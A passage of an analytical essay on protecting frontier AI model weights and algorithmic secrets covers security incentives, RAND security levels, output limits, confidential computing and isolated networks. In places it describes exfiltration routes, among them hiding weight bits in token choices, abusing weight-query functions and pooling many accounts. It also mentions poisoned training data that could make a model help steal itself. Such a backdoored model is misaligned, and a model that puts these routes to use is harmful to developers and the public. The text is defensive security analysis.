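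However, a theft that lowers prices benefits customers at the owner's expense. The owner then has more reason to prevent the theft than society does, at least until the prospect of theft discourages companies from developing new models. So the externality argument is strongest for models with dangerous abilities that nobody else can yet offer, and weak for models whose main value is commercial and that free models will match in a few months.

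A developer may also escape losses because nobody discovers the theft, or because the developer discovers it and keeps quiet. If only one theft in five cost the company its $5 billion in the worked case with friction, the average loss per theft would be $1 billion. The best extra budget is zero whenever the average loss is below about $1.33 billion.

It is hard to establish how often thefts stay secret. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. In a February 2024 talk, which he published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said that victims never detect most attacks by states. As evidence, he compared the targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency records with publicly disclosed attacks, and said that most of the targets were missing from the public disclosures. This is good evidence that most attacks are not made public, but weaker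 evidence that the victims did not notice them, since a company can find an intruder and tell nobody.

Concealed thefts and undetected thefts affect spending differently. A company that detects a theft but hides it avoids embarrassment, but it still knows that its defences failed and can improve them. A company that never detects the theft may still lose sales to the thief, but it will blame something else and keep underestimating v.

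### Competition that punishes delay

Anderson explains why software companies released insecure products for years. Software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, customers find it hard to switch, and a product becomes more useful as more people use it. In such a market, the first company to attract many customers may keep them, so companies have a financial reason to release products early and fix the flaws later. Anderson calls this "perfectly rational behaviour" where these conditions hold.

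Frontier AI has high fixed costs, but it meets the other conditions less fully. Many business customers can switch to another company's model with modest changes to their software. A developer that releases a model two months late therefore loses some sales during those months but can win customers back with its next model, so the delay costs it less than permanently losing a whole market would.

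Even so, the cost of friction can easily exceed the security budget. The $281 million of friction in the worked case is only about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate of $65 billion. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A developer that works 10 percent more slowly for a year loses 1.2 months of progress, which could erase much of such a lead.

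Some of this friction is a loss only to the company. When a delay sends customers to a rival, the rival gains the sales, and society loses little beyond the difference between the two products. If two of the three dollars of friction in the worked case were sales that moved to a rival, the best budget for society would rise from $512 million to $766 million, while the best budget for the company would stay at $94 million. Competition can therefore widen the gap between the two budgets.

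Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes this in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as a tragedy of the commons. A company that slows down by 10 percent loses ground to its American rivals, but none would lose ground if they all slowed down equally. Each would still prefer that the others slow down while it carried on at full speed, so a promise to slow down together would be hard to keep without enforcement.

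This mechanism is plausible, and the evidence for it comes mainly from people who have worked at the companies. That evidence does not show that every delayed security measure was too costly, because a company that gave security a low priority would also say that competition forced it to wait.

### Suppliers, staff and weak neighbours

A developer's security also depends on other companies. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using two airlines that must each decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens will catch every bomb in the bags its own passengers check in, but not a bomb in a bag transferred from the other airline.

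In their numerical example, screening costs 185 and an explosion costs 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of an explosion from its own luggage. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 10 percent chance that a bomb arrives from there. Two explosions do no more damage than one. The expected cost to an airline is then:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
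|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not screen | 200 | 280 |

An airline saves money by screening bags if the other airline screens too. If the other doesn't, screening costs more than it saves, because a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway. The airlines may therefore both screen, at a cost of 185 each, or both refuse, at a cost of 280 each. If both refuse, neither can lower its cost by screening alone. But an airline that trusts the other to screen is better off screening too, whereas two companies that promise each other to slow down would each gain by breaking the promise.

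Kunreuther and Heal say that computer networks have a similar structure, since an intruder who reaches one machine can often reach the rest. AI developers share some of these connections because they rent servers from the same cloud companies, use much of the same software and hire one another's staff. If a researcher takes a secret method from a careful company to a careless one, a spy can learn it there, so the careful company gets less protection from its security spending.

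Ladish recounts that Chinese attackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others. The intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion, by his account, and the government badly wanted to protect it. The case is good evidence that weak suppliers put a project's secrets at risk, and it also shows that a strong motive to protect something does not guarantee success.

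In the airline example, interdependence does not reduce spending much. One airline's choice depends on the other's only if screening costs between 180 and 200. Below that range screening is always worthwhile, and above it never is. The effect grows with the number of unprotected airlines. If ten others each had a 10 percent chance of passing on a bomb, screening would be worth only 200 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 70.

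The comparison is weaker still for model weights, because a rival's poor security does not expose a developer's own weights unless the two share a supplier or software that the attacker can exploit. A thief who wants any good model will also try the easiest target, which gives each developer a reason to be better protected than its rivals. Kunreuther and Heal list protection against theft among the problems with a different structure. Interdependence therefore better explains underspending on the security of secret methods and shared software than underspending on the security of weights.

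### Buyers who cannot see security

A company might still invest in security if customers paid more for it, but customers cannot easily tell a well-protected developer from one that merely claims to be. Anderson compares such markets to a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers would offer at most the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars would refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars would be left and the price would fall to $1,000.

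If a developer spends an extra $200 million on security and raises its prices to recover the money, customers see a more expensive product that looks the same as before. The owner of a good used car has a similar problem when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

Even a customer who could inspect a developer's defences might not pay much for better protection of the weights. A law firm wants its own documents to stay private, but it can go on using the model if someone steals a copy. Better information for customers would therefore raise spending on protecting their data more than spending on protecting weights. Spending on weights would rise more if the information reached people who stand to lose from a theft, such as investors, insurers and governments.

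### Do developers already have reason enough?

Developers have strong motives to protect their models, although all these explanations assume that companies stop investing in security too soon. A frontier model is the main product of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, and a public theft could damage the company's reputation with customers and governments. Ladish thinks the companies are far from secure enough, but he accepts that private incentives may be sufficient for SL3 and, for some companies, SL4. In 2022 he was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team. By February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people and expected to double soon.

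That growth shows that a developer will invest heavily in security when no law requires it. The investment may still have been too small, because Anthropic itself was growing quickly and its models were becoming more attractive to thieves.

Aschenbrenner gives another example of private incentives. He reports that people at quantitative trading firms, which use secret mathematical methods to buy and sell shares, told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep their secrets. This is hearsay, and firms that failed to keep their secrets may have closed before he could hear about them. But it fits the economic argument well, since a trading firm that leaks its methods bears nearly all of the loss.

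Private incentives look much weaker for SL5. Ladish guessed that this level would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but he had little confidence in the figure. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure alone. If that were the other two thirds of its budget, SL5 would cost $20 billion a year. Even if this spending eliminated a 30 percent annual chance of theft, it would be justified only if each theft would cost the developer more than $67 billion. Few developers could expect a private loss of that size. It is also far from obvious that society should want to spend so much on every model, rather than on a few of the most dangerous.

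The cost may be much lower than that, because guards, isolated networks and security staff need not grow in proportion to the number of chips. A guess from 2024 is a poor basis for a budget more than two years later. But unless the true cost is many times lower, private incentives are most likely to fail at SL5.

### Can security destroy what it protects?

Brundage makes the best case for caution about adding security. He says that security does harm mainly by slowing people down, and that some measures could do more harm than any theft. If a company let each researcher see only a small part of its work, fewer people would spot mistakes or suggest improvements. If it required government security clearances, it would lose many non-citizens its research depends on. If measures that protected its secrets drove its best researchers to a competitor, it would lose its ability to produce new ones.

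Aschenbrenner replies that the United States would do better to move at 90 percent speed and keep all its secrets than to move at full speed and lose them all at once. That is true, but real choices are less extreme, because strict measures will not stop every leak and rivals will not get everything immediately without them.

A fairer test is how much a measure delays the followers. Open-weight models stayed roughly four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. If that gap holds steady, the followers are advancing as fast as the leaders. A measure that slows the leader by 10 percent sets it back 1.2 months a year, so it protects the lead only if it delays the followers by more than that. It would do so if they depend heavily on stolen methods, but not if they make most of their progress through their own research, published papers and distillation. Nobody outside the companies and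 the intelligence agencies seems to know which is closer to the truth.

Aschenbrenner also argues that early, gradual measures are less disruptive than an emergency crackdown later. This is persuasive for anything that takes years to build, such as a secure data centre, but less so for rules about whom staff may talk to, which a company could introduce in a week and which impose a burden every day they are in force.

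The objection also applies much less to weights than to methods. As Brundage points out, even the company's own researchers rarely need direct access to the weights file, so a developer can tightly restrict it. This would hinder research somewhat, particularly for people who need to examine a model's internal workings, but far less than if colleagues stopped discussing their ideas. Brundage himself concludes that weights are worth protecting, and that governments and companies should share the cost of developing the tools to do so.

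### Does security encourage a race?

In a forum post, *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan raises a different objection, which is that better security might make AI development faster and more dangerous. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a far more capable AI could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Better security moves the world towards the second situation.

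Another reason weak security might make a race less intense is that a country expecting to steal the winner's model has less to fear from coming second.

Jordan notices a problem with his own argument. If states could almost certainly steal models from the leading developers, as he believes, investors should already be refusing to pay for them, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Investors probably still pay because theft does not destroy most of a developer's profits. A spy agency with a stolen model does not compete with the developer for customers. If investors do not much mind the present risk of theft, reducing it should not make them much more willing to invest.

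The argument is stronger for governments, which care about military advantage more than sales. But theft can also start a race. Aschenbrenner fears that if China stole a model capable of automating AI research, China and the United States would both rush ahead without time for safety work. Whether security intensifies or eases a race therefore depends on how rivals respond to falling behind, since they might give up, catch up by honest means or try harder to steal. Jordan also concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse, because a criminal with a stolen model is dangerous whether or not governments are racing.

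On present evidence, this is a poor reason to leave weights unprotected, though it gives more reason to ask what a government plans to do with an AI lead that nobody can steal.

### What public figures can and cannot settle

The few public figures on security investment mostly concern staff. Apart from Ladish's account of Anthropic's team, the most useful comes from an earlier version (October 2024) of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. In it, Anthropic said it expected its next security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, which would be 100 to 200 people in a company of 2,000.

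This was a forecast, so the number of people Anthropic actually employed on security may have differed. It also covers "security-adjacent" work, much of which could have little to do with theft. And because Anthropic spends billions of dollars on computing, the share of its staff working on security is a poor guide to the share of its spending that goes to security.

A published budget would help, but it could not settle the question alone. Suppose two developers each have a 30 percent chance of losing $5 billion, and neither has any friction costs. The first can halve its risk with $10 million, perhaps because its systems are simple. The second needs $1 billion to do the same. By the Gordon-Loeb formula, the first should spend about $112 million, which would leave it with a 2.4 percent chance of theft. The second should spend about $225 million, which would leave it with a 24 percent chance.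 The second developer would be ten times as likely to lose its weights despite spending twice as much, even though each had spent the right amount for its own purposes.

To judge how much a developer has reason to spend, an outsider would need to know what its security spending achieves, which measures slow its research and by how much, and who would bear the losses from a theft. Developers could measure some of this themselves. They could hire the same red team before and after a major investment and compare how long each break-in took, or record how many hours researchers lose waiting for access. The harm to other people is harder to estimate, and a developer has little reason to pay for an estimate that might show it should spend more.

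## Protecting the weights, level by level

The order in which a developer invests in security measures matters because later measures often depend on earlier ones. RAND's levels are therefore cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also taken every measure listed for SL1 and SL2. RAND advises developers to finish one level before investing in the next, though they may have to start early on measures that take years.

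| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Mostly in a cloud provider's data centre | Only on servers, never on laptops | A few central locations, on machines with no less secure uses | Servers physically separate from everything else | A completely isolated network, or special tamperproof hardware |
| Limit on outgoing data | None | None | On some research access, for example 1 percent of the weights' size a year | On every continuous connection, for example 5 percent a year | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
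| Independent layers of defence | Not specified | Not specified | Two | Four | Eight |
| Security team | Perhaps one person | Someone qualified on call at all hours | 24 people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people or more | As SL4, plus a dedicated team that hunts for unknown flaws |

A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. If an attacker had a 20 percent chance of breaking each independent layer, they would have a 4 percent chance of breaking two and a 0.16 percent chance of breaking four. Real layers are rarely that independent, since one bribed administrator may be able to switch off several.

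The 2024 lists were a rough guide. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the SL3 list into a framework of 262 controls, aimed at 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most entries in the catalogue are general rules that leave some details to the organisation. The entry on exfiltration, for instance, requires an organisation to prevent it and to test its defences at an interval it chooses. RAND designed the SL3 framework so that a developer could implement it in stages within 6 to 12 months.

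### Counting the copies

A developer first needs to know where its weights are. Researchers copy models to run experiments, and each copy gives a thief another target. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security* that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that helps AI companies prepare for the highest security level.

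At SL2, the developer moves all copies of the weights to servers and encrypts them. It keeps the keys in a separate system and either blocks stray copies or searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few central locations, and staff can no longer copy them on their own. A new full copy, perhaps for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

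These steps protect the weights from someone who steals a laptop or stumbles on a neglected server, but not from someone who can get into the official locations. They also slow down researchers, who used to copy a model whenever they wanted to try something and now have to share a copy or ask for one.

Once the developer knows where every real copy is, it can also plant a fake one. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the fake, so any access to it is a sign of an intruder. RAND includes such traps at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

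### Fewer people and fewer programs

At SL3, RAND suggests a separate limit for each kind of access. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts its output. At most 50 may work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and at most 20 may make copies.

Such limits reduce the chance that someone with access steals the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing them, whether for money, out of anger or under threat. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one steals the weights in a given year is about 63 percent. With 100 it is about 10 percent, and with 20 it is about 2 percent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the risk shrinks in much the same way for any small probability.

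RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The right number depends on what people can do with their access, because a hundred people who can only send questions to a model are a smaller risk than ten who can copy the weights.

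Screening reduces the risk from people who still have access to the weights. RAND recommends checking them every six months and training their colleagues to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that colleagues had noticed something wrong before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

Programs need the same treatment as people, because a flaw in any program that can read the weights may give an attacker the same access. RAND wants this code to be short and simple, with as little outside software as possible. This is hard in machine learning because popular tools rely on many third-party packages. RAND thinks these tools would probably fail a strict SL4 review, so a developer would have to secure them at great expense or write its own. Researchers would lose some familiar tools and wait longer for new ones.

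### Interfaces that never hand over the file

At SL3, even authorised staff lose direct access to the file, which few of them need. RAND offers three ways to let them keep working:

- **A reviewed service.** The user sends text and gets text back. Researchers who are training the model further can send inputs and corrections through similar channels without seeing the weights.
- **A server with restricted output.** The researcher can run any code on the weights, but only a trickle of data can come out.
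- **An isolated room.** The researcher can do anything with the weights on a computer with no outside connections, and guards make sure that no phone or storage device enters or leaves.

Such services are easy to get wrong. If a developer writes a function that returns a single weight so that a researcher can check it, anyone who can call the function a trillion times, once for each weight, can copy a trillion-weight model. RAND warns that a function that lets users choose how to score the model's output can leak the weights in a similar way.

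A good interface stops employees, and outsiders who have stolen an employee's password, from simply copying the weights. It does not prevent distillation. The restrictions most hinder people who study how models work internally. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, meet none of the three conditions because they give the user the full weights.

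### Two people for each sensitive act

An employee who can change the interface can remove its protection. SL3 therefore requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and adopting it. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other while both employees slept.

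The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle more widely. It requires two approvals for critical operations on the weights, one of them from a custodian with the developer's highest internal clearance. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers, so that neither half works alone.

If 20 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that at least two try in the same year is only about 0.02 percent, roughly a hundredth of the chance that at least one does. This assumes they act independently, but a spy agency that has recruited one employee will look for another. A busy colleague may also approve a thief's change without reading it. RAND also warns about software that lets an engineer force a change through in an emergency, since a thief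 can use the same override.

This measure causes the most difficulty in emergencies. If a service fails at three in the morning, one engineer can no longer repair it alone. At SL5, RAND would have the developer leave the service down rather than break a security rule.

### Limiting outgoing data

All these measures can fail if an attacker finds a previously unknown flaw, but a limit on outgoing data still works. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The developer can enforce the limit in hardware, for example with a cable that cannot carry more, so no intruder can raise it by changing a setting.

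The table shows how long a thief would need to steal the weights at several data-transfer limits. The middle columns give the times for a full 1-terabyte file and a 100-gigabyte version of it. The last column shows how much ordinary text each limit allows, at about four bytes per token.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 100 gigabytes | Tokens allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
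| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 28 hours | 21.6 billion |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 4 months | 216 million |
| 5 percent of the file a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | 34 million |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example for a research server) | 285 years | 29 years | 2.4 million |

A thief may not need the whole file. Rounding each weight to four bits can shrink the file to a half or a quarter of its size, and the model still performs fairly well. Many models also consist of partly separate sections, called experts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size.

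A limit on data transfer only has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing. For a released model, that is until a comparable free one appears, which takes roughly three to eight months. At 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need four months to copy just the smaller version and would risk discovery every day. An unreleased model keeps its value for longer, so it needs a tighter limit.

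RAND's own examples show how easily such a limit can loosen. For research servers, it suggests a total output of less than 1 percent of the weights' size a year, or 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. It also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with no more than 50 accounts, which together could take out 600 gigabytes a year. A single dishonest researcher would need eight years to remove 100 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts, for example through a flaw in the system that manages them, could do it in two months.

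### When the product is outgoing data

A public service is much harder to protect, because sending out data is its purpose. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out roughly 4 terabytes of text. Any cap on outgoing data high enough to serve its customers would let a thief who took over the whole connection remove a 1-terabyte model in six hours. A more careful thief who used only 1 percent of the traffic would need 25 days.

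The SL4 example in the table would allow 34 million tokens a day, about one thirty-thousandth of what this service needs. Spreading the service over many data centres would not solve the problem, because if each had its own allowance of 5 percent a year, a thief inside 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each.

One remedy is to shrink the legitimate traffic. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress replies before they leave and lower the limit on outgoing data to match. If this made the text ten times smaller, the service would still send out 400 gigabytes a day, enough to carry a one-terabyte model in two and a half days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes having a weaker model outside the protected area write the full reply, while the most capable model only answers the weaker model's short questions. If the service handled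 a billion requests a day and the strong model could send 10 bits for each, 1.25 gigabytes would leave the protected area each day, and a thief would need more than two years to take the model. Customers would get lower-quality answers because the best model would no longer write them.

The developer can also check what the data contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends fixed formats and quotas for outgoing data, identity checks on customers, and a rule that every message leaving the server must answer an incoming request. Under that rule, an intruder needs customer accounts to receive the file and cannot send it to an arbitrary outside address.

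RAND suggests limiting each set of credentials to about 100 tokens a second. At that rate, a single account would need about 79 years to receive a terabyte, but 1,000 accounts would need only about a month. A developer therefore has to notice when many accounts belong to the same customer.

A thief can also hide the weights inside replies that look normal. When a model could continue a sentence with either of two equally good words, an intruder who controls the server can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. At one hidden bit per token, a trillion tokens a day would carry 125 gigabytes. Defenders could greatly reduce this leak by rerunning a sample of replies on a trusted machine to check that the model would have produced the same words. If the check left room for only one hidden bit in every hundred tokens, stealing a terabyte would take more than two years. But the check takes computing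 power, and small differences between chips can change the words a model produces even when there is no theft.

RAND's experts disagreed more heatedly about output limits than about most other measures. Some called them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Each view makes sense for a different kind of system. Output limits suit a research server or an unreleased model, whose users need little output. On a mass-market service, a limit on total traffic that is loose enough for customers is too loose to stop a thief.

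### Protecting weights while they are in use

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. That may include staff of the cloud company that owns the machine.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The hardware sets aside a protected area and blocks the rest of the machine from reading it. Before the owner of the weights sends the key, the chip proves that it is genuine and running approved software, by signing a message with a secret key the manufacturer built into it. This proof is called attestation.

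RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the most promising next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use with AI chips. RAND also set four conditions for it: the protected area must resist physical attacks, the key that decrypts the weights must never leave that area, only code that the developer has audited and signed may run there, and that code may output only the model's replies.

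The technology has improved a good deal since then. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) takes for granted that it works and measures how much it slows a model down. After changes to software and settings, a protected model ran almost as fast as an unprotected one. For a company with a computing bill like Anthropic's, about $40 billion a year, a 1 percent slowdown everywhere would waste about $400 million a year.

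Physical attacks remain a weakness of confidential computing. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers exclude these attacks from the threats they promise to stop, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists people with physical access among those the technology keeps out. Thiergart and colleagues add that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a break-in to that processor could expose the weights.

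Attackers may also be able to combine harmless operations into a harmful one. A program that moves data between chips and a program that saves results to a disk may each pass review, but running one after the other might save the weights to the disk. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no defence against this, and describe two possible defences. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or the developer could merge many small steps into a few large programs and verify those.

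Confidential computing therefore offers good protection against a hacked server or a snooping cloud provider. It offers less against a state with physical access to the hardware, and none against an insider who persuades colleagues to approve a malicious program. The approval requirement slows researchers, because code they once ran immediately now needs an audit and a signature.

### Cutting the network off

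At SL5, the developer disconnects the weights from the outside world. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public plan for doing this. It has 43 controls, fewer than RAND's 262 for SL3, because it covers only what a developer must prepare years ahead. A complete SL5 system would also need most of the controls that high-security government systems already use.

The plan places one network inside another. The outer network, where staff develop models and run experiments, has no connection to the internet. It contains sealed areas called Weight Enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and everything that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody may write or try out code there. If an AI model in the enclave designs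 an experiment, it can send out a short plan for less capable models in the outer network to carry out.

The plan also requires rooms with access to the network to follow American rules for handling top-secret intelligence, with interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, as far as safety codes allow, no windows. Computers give off faint radio signals that a nearby spy can record and decode, so the draft calls for metal shielding around the racks that hold the weights. The shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power ten billion times.

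Isolating a network stops ordinary remote hacking, because there is no connection to attack, but people can still infiltrate it. RAND cites a report that a Dutch mole helped carry out the Stuxnet attack on Iran. Stealing a frontier model from an isolated network should be harder than sabotage, which requires getting a small program in, because the thief has to get a terabyte out. RAND would let data leave such a network only on small discs, after review by several people, and would cap the total at 50 gigabytes a month. For a 1-terabyte model, that cap is 12 times the SL4 allowance, so much of the protection has to come from the reviewers.

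The burden on research is severe. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange data constantly. Under the draft, two enclaves cannot connect directly, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day by courier, but they call this speculative and accept that training across sites may be impossible.

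The rules would affect staff's daily work. Thiergart told an audience in 2025 that AI engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert, that many are not US citizens, and that government clearances take too long. To accommodate them, the 2026 draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco and replaces government clearances with five internal grades of vetting. But only people with the highest grade may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Taken literally, the draft requires every researcher who works on the network either to hold the highest grade, which it describes as one for custodians of the weights, or to be escorted by someone who does.

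### Checking the hardware

Network isolation can fail if the machines inside the network are compromised. An attacker who alters a chip at the factory can bypass every other defence, because the chip enforces them. RAND's SL4 list already requires a security audit of all hardware, and in 2024 RAND considered AI chips and network cards a particularly large gap.

Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to vet their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers, to inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. They require connections between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

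Testing a sample of chips works poorly against a careful attacker. If a delivery of 100,000 chips contains 10 altered ones, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them, and testing may not detect the alteration even then. Choosing trustworthy suppliers matters more, but only a few companies make leading AI chips, and a developer that rejects one of them may wait a long time for replacements.

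The draft also covers tampering with training data. An attacker could hide a pattern in the data that teaches a model to misbehave on a signal, for instance by helping someone steal the model. The draft requires all outside data to stay in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, with human reviewers checking suspicious cases. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no screening method yet works reliably against a skilled attacker.

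### Time and money

RAND's target of 6 to 12 months for reaching SL3 is short enough to fit between two generations of models. RAND designed the framework to meet that target, so the figure does not show how long any particular developer would take. A company with scattered copies of its weights and old software would presumably need longer than one that had already reached SL2.

It is harder to estimate when a developer could reach SL4. RAND says this level may require changes to how data centres are built, and doubts that standard cloud services could provide it. If a developer rents its computers, its timetable therefore depends largely on its suppliers.

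The dates for SL5 are targets, not forecasts. In May 2025, Thiergart said the work needed to happen within one to two years, and her group aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three. The target in the 2026 draft is 2028 or 2029. By then, a developer should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, provided it has already built the facilities and bought suitable chips. The chips limit how soon this can happen, because manufacturers must include the security features before they finalise a design. A customer who asks for them later has to wait for the next design.

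Estimates of cost are much rarer than estimates of time, but staff numbers give a starting point. Assuming each member of a security team costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, the 100 people RAND suggests for SL4 would cost $50 million a year. That is 0.125 percent of a $40 billion computing bill. Under RAND's 5 percent rule, a company with 4,000 employees would already need 200 security staff at SL3, so moving to SL4 depends more on the skill of the staff than on their number. At least ten members of the SL4 team should have first-hand experience of dealing with state attackers.

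Salaries are therefore a small part of the cost of the higher levels. The rest comes from buildings, special hardware and slower work, and nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of these costs. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take a third of a company's budget but did not break the figure down. A developer could narrow the range cheaply by running one research team under SL5 rules for a few months and measuring how much less it produced.

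### What nobody can buy yet

Several parts of SL5 do not exist at the scale a frontier developer needs. AI chips that control access to their own memory and resist physical attack are not on the market, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether they will arrive in time as an open question. Private companies also cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, so the draft acknowledges that they may need government help.

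The most useful device still missing may be one that RAND proposed for serving models to the public. It would hold the weights and answer requests, but have no way of outputting the weights. The proposal adapts the hardware security module, a tamperproof box in which organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their secret keys. The box uses the key to sign documents but never reveals it. RAND judged its device far more robust than its other proposals, but in 2024 knew of no working example. The device would have to hold terabytes of data rather than a short key, and work closely with many others like it.

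Without that device, a developer may be unable to protect a model at SL5 and sell it at the same time. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep running its models for users at that level, and the network in the 2026 draft has no public connections. For a model already on sale, the largest cost of SL5 could therefore be losing all of its revenue. For a model used only in the developer's own research, SL5 would mainly mean paying for construction and working more slowly. Thiergart and colleagues have the second situation in mind, since their main example is a company close to automating AI research.

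## Protecting algorithmic secrets

Limits on outgoing data protect weights because weight files are very large, but they do little to protect algorithmic secrets. RAND's example limit for a research server is 400 kilobytes an hour, at which a thief could send a five-kilobyte outline of the transformer in 45 seconds. An employee who remembers the idea can pass it on without using the network. Protecting algorithmic secrets therefore depends mainly on who learns them, where those people work and whom they talk to.

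### A trick and a pipeline

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard a secret is to guard: size, access, medium and observability. Two more, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies all six to two invented examples. One is a tuning trick, a better rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. The other is a training pipeline, all the software that prepares the data, coordinates thousands of chips and recovers when some fail.

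| Property | Tuning trick | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access: who needs it for their work | A few researchers at first, then everyone who trains models | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
| Medium: where it is | Memories, chat messages, slides, a few lines of code | Code repositories, settings files, manuals and the engineers' experience |
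| Observability: what outsiders can infer | Almost nothing, since the finished model shows no trace of it | That the company can train large models reliably, but not how |
| Transferability | High, since it works on most models and chips | Low, since it depends on one company's chips and tools |
| Shelf life | Until a rival thinks of it, which could take weeks or years | Several years for the whole, though parts go out of date with new chips |

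The pipeline is too large to memorise but far smaller than the weights. At 40 bytes a line, its 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes, which could be sent out in five hours under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. The pipeline's size also helps the defender because a thief has to copy files, which leaves records that a security team can search, whereas someone can explain the tuning trick in conversation without leaving a record.

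The trick also becomes harder to protect as it proves useful, because more teams need it. A developer could build it into a shared program so that most engineers can use it without knowing how it works, but whoever maintains the program would still have to know.

### Forty-four ways to lose a secret

In May 2025, RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco on how attackers might obtain such secrets. Ten experts attended and another ten took part remotely in their own time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts individually. Their final list has 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six are:

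- former employees;
- elicitation, which means steering a friendly conversation towards the secret;
- surveillance from outside the building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- shoulder surfing, such as reading a researcher's screen on a train;
- tampering with training data so that a model collects or passes on secrets.

Five of these work by watching people or getting them to talk. That fits the experts' greatest worry, which is that spies will get information from people through human intelligence methods such as bribery, blackmail, seduction and planting a recruit.

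The experts also judged that even amateurs could feasibly carry out several attacks, including using passwords that staff have left exposed, finding a badly configured system, tricking employees, learning from former staff and tampering with the free software that developers build on. These attacks succeed mostly because of the defender's mistakes. A developer should fix those mistakes, such as keeping meeting notes in a shared folder that anyone can open, before it pays for more unusual defenses like soundproof rooms.

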